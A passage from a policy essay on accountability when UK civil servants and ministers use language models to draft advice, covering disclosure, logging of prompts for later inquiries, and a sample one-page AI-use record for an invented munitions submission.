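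The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system instead.

The codes don't fully close this gap, because their strictest rules depend on what people knew. Officials must not "knowingly mislead" ministers, and the Ministerial Code expects a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign. A minister who repeats a model's false figure in good faith only has to correct it at the earliest opportunity. That is fair to the minister, but it means careless reliance on a model will rarely break the rules with the heaviest penalties.

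The director's signature would mean more if it covered something the director could know. Two officials could divide the 60 claims between them and check them all in an hour. The director could then sign to confirm that these two named officials had done the checks, and personally vouch for the one or two judgements on which the recommendation depends. People would remain responsible, and each would have time to do their part. This works only if the director can refuse to sign when nobody has done the checks, even the evening before a deadline.

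### Telling a judgement from a summary

"Respondents were worried about ammunition" is a summary of what other people think, whereas "Ammunition stocks are too low" is the department's own judgement, which officials have to defend.

Language models can easily blur the difference between a judgement and a finding. For example, an official might give a model twelve reports on how long a war will last, with estimates ranging from six weeks to three years, and ask for a summary. The model might return "The evidence suggests a conflict of around a year." That figure may not appear in any of the reports. The model has weighed them against each other, which is a judgement, but the word "evidence" makes the result look like a finding. A hurried official could write the same sentence, but would at least know that they had weighed the reports.

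The minister can't detect this by reading the submission. If the private office then runs the submission through another summarising tool, the minister may see only "War likely to last a year".

Each important sentence in the submission should show whose view it is, with an opening such as "the army's 2025 stock count found", "we judge" or "we have assumed". If a sentence begins "the evidence suggests", the official should replace those words with one of these openings or delete the sentence. The main judgement should also appear on the first page in the expert's own words, and the private office should send the minister that page without summarising it.

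### When the minister asks a chatbot

Ministers can consult a model themselves. In March 2025 New Scientist published some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. His department had refused a broader request that would have mixed his personal and official use, then released the official conversations. Kyle had asked the chatbot to explain terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion", to suggest podcasts he might appear on, and to say why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The department said his use of ChatGPT did not replace officials' advice.

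Looking up a term does no harm. The question about small businesses was closer to policy, and answering it was part of his officials' job. A minister who has already read a tidy list of causes may judge the submission against it.

The Ministerial Code does not forbid ministers from consulting a language model. Under the Code, ministers must weigh officials' advice alongside "other considerations and advice", and they have always listened to friends, newspapers and party colleagues, some of them less reliable than a good model. A chatbot can also explain an acronym to a new minister who is too embarrassed to ask in a meeting with generals.

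A minister who reads the submission first, and then asks a model what a critic would want to know, will go into the meeting with better questions. If the minister instead asks the model for the answer, they may mistake an answer that matches the officials' advice for a second opinion, when both could come from the same model. Either way, the minister should use a system approved for the material and show officials the model's output so that they can respond to it.

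The release of Kyle's records established that a minister's chats can be subject to disclosure. This is good for accountability, but it may encourage later ministers to ask questions aloud instead of typing them.

### What a later inquiry would find

Suppose a war in 2033 exposes a shortage of shells, and an inquiry investigates why the 2026 review recommended drones. The inquiry would need the prompts, the files officials attached, the model version, the model's answers and some account of what officials did with those answers.

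The inquiry would have trouble finding out which Ministry of Defence documents to examine. According to the freedom of information answer that Thomas reported on 13 November 2026, the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

The official who knows a subject is the right person to check a paragraph about it, and a central log of every use of a model, including minor corrections, would be useless. If 10,000 staff used a model five times a day, the log would gain 50,000 entries daily. But a strategic review has a few dozen authors and perhaps a dozen judgements that matter, which is few enough to record. If officials don't record their checks, nobody can later tell which paragraphs someone checked and which everyone assumed someone else had checked.

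Government-wide guidance has focused on responsibility. In late September 2026, new advice told civil servants to use AI only when they needed it, to prefer smaller models and to keep prompts few and short, mainly to save energy and money. It also told them they need not thank chatbots. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the advice changed within days because it did not reflect the government's ambition to expand the use of AI.

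The new version tells staff to check output for inaccuracy, bias and unfairness, protect sensitive information and use the systems their departments provide. It adds, "You are responsible for any content or decisions you make using AI". Dropping the advice about small models was an improvement for strategic reviews, since a cheaper model can give different advice on the use of force. But some of the discarded text was sensible, including the suggestion to consider whether a spreadsheet would be enough. The rules that Koopman describes cover how officials use a model and check its work, but would not by themselves create a record for an inquiry to examine.

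The government has a scheme for publishing records of algorithmic tools, and the science ministry published its account of Consult under it. These records describe a tool in general but don't show which sentences in a ministerial submission came from it.

If a team keeps logs of its exchanges with a language model, a later inquiry could know more than the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War did. People's memories change once they know how things turned out, so an official asked in 2033 about a choice made in 2026 will struggle to recall it without being influenced by a war that followed. A saved prompt preserves the exact question, including any hint about the answer the official wanted. Five thousand exchanges of 2,000 words each take up only about 60 megabytes, roughly the size of a one-minute phone video. Controlling access is harder, because the logs may contain secrets and personal details.

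A later inquiry can't cross-examine the model or count on getting the same answer by rerunning an old prompt, so the review team has to save the outputs as well as the prompts. Even a full log records only what officials typed and received. If an official reads an answer and then argues for it in a meeting, the log won't show that the answer persuaded them, so the team also needs officials to write down their own reasons.

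### Proposals for sign-off and disclosure

Turobov and Coyle, who compared ways of analysing United Nations documents, recommend putting the main safeguard in place before the work begins. They want each department's accountable officer to approve the whole workflow, including its trade-offs and a clear rule on whether documents may be sent outside the department. Each product should then have its own written protocol that sets out the model's role, the steps, the output format and the requirement to support every label with a quotation. They warn that a department that pays for the tool but not for people to write and test protocols takes on the risk without the benefit.

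Approving a workflow once for many papers takes little effort and stops the choice of method from falling to whoever signs the software contract. But a sound workflow can still produce a bad paper, and the officer who approved it months earlier will not have seen the text that reaches the minister.

Under a proposal for American intelligence agencies, analysts would mark which parts of a finished product came from a model and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would keep audit logs and review mistakes to find out whether a model had contributed to them. The logs and reviews are worth having. Marking individual passages is harder, particularly if the model played a large part in the reasoning. If an official rewrites a model's argument in their own words, no label fits the passage neatly, because a person wrote it but the idea came from the model.

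The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) apply to the officials who use a model as well as to the text they produce. Fourie and colleagues want officials to choose deliberately what a model is for and to remain able to do the work without it. They also want a specific person to answer for each decision to which a model contributed, and officials to ask at every stage whom the model may have under-represented. They add that disclosure supports a policy's legitimacy only if the team has already applied the other four principles; admitting that nobody checked the figures, for example, does not make them reliable.

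The disclosure in their own brief states that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit, and that the authors verified every claim. This is far more informative than "prepared with the assistance of AI", but it would not be enough for a strategic review because it doesn't name the model or indicate what the authors changed in response to its criticism.

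These proposals fit together quite well. A department can approve the workflow once, the team can keep the logs, and a named official can attach a short record to the few papers that matter most. There may soon be an opportunity to require this. In *Civil Servants*, a written answer, the Cabinet Office minister said that the Cabinet Secretary plans to refresh the Civil Service Code (Thomas-Symonds, 2026). The code already requires accurate records, and the refreshed version could also require officials to be able to explain their advice without the tool that helped them write it.

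### A one-page record

The record below belongs to an invented ministerial submission on whether to buy ammunition or drones.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the decision, and who answers for the advice? | Whether to spend the next £5 billion on ammunition or drones. Ruth Carter, deputy director for munitions, recommends ammunition and answers for the advice. |
| Which judgement matters most? | "It is likely, with low confidence, that our shells would last less than 30 days of heavy fighting." The chief munitions analyst wrote this sentence, and nobody has edited it. |
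| What did a model do? | It sorted 350 responses by theme, shortened pages 3 to 5 and suggested 20 options. One of these, sharing stocks with an ally, is among the final four. |
| What did people do first? | Three officials sealed estimates of how long the shells would last: 20, 28 and 35 days. The model then estimated 60, but it had counted shells that are too old to fire safely. |
| How did people check its work? | Two officials read 100 responses before they saw the themes, and added one theme. Reviewers opened all 34 references. They found 13 of 20 planted errors and corrected 8 real ones, so about 4 may remain. |
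| Would the advice be different without the model? | Probably not, but the minister would have three options instead of four. |
| Who disagrees? | The air force's head of planning expects a short war and would buy drones. Annex B gives the argument in the planner's own words. |
| Where is the evidence? | The review archive, folder 14, holds the prompts, attached files, outputs, dates and model version. |

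A minister who has only a minute should read the main judgement and the disagreement. Together they show that the recommendation depends on a low-confidence estimate and on how long the war lasts, which the minister might not learn from a confidently worded covering page. The other answers are mainly for the accounting officer, the challenge panel and any later inquiry.

The line about whether the advice would be different without the model is the hardest to fill in, because officials may not know how much a suggestion influenced them. "We can't tell" is an acceptable answer, but on a £5 billion decision it gives the head of the review a good reason to order a parallel run before the paper goes to ministers.

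If a paper states that four errors may remain, the minister knows that a few probably do and can ask whether any of them could change the recommendation. Some officials will be nervous about including the estimate because an opposition MP could quote it, but papers written entirely by people also contain errors, and nobody estimates how many.

A team that has kept its logs could complete the record in about 40 minutes. Over a year-long review, completing one for each of 12 important papers would take eight hours. Completing one for each of the 60 papers that such a review might produce would take 40 hours, much of it spent describing grammar corrections. The checks themselves take longer, but a team that skips them to save time should have to write "none" in the row for checks.

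Past cases suggest that keeping such a record is worth the effort. When an MP asked Luke Pollard whether a human would read every response to the defence review, a record would have let him answer yes or no. In Newfoundland and Labrador, a log would probably have shown where the false references in the education plan came from. If Deloitte's team in Australia had been required to state how many references someone had opened, it might have found the invented ones before publication.

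The record could also do harm. In experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less if that person discloses using AI. A minister might therefore dismiss sound advice because a model sorted the responses, and officials who expect this might hide their use of a model. The simplest remedy is to attach the record to every important paper, including those prepared without a model, so that the record itself carries no stigma.

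People may also fill in the records badly. By the sixth paper, someone will copy the answers from the fifth or ask a model to write them. Someone outside the team should compare a few randomly chosen records with the logs. If three of the 12 records are wrong, checking two gives a 45% chance of finding at least one wrong record, and checking five gives an 84% chance.

Officials will be less frank if they expect the whole record to become public. The Freedom of Information Act has exemptions that can protect candid advice, so the department can keep the full version internal and publish a shorter statement with the review. That statement should at least name the tools, describe what each one did and say whether people read all the responses.
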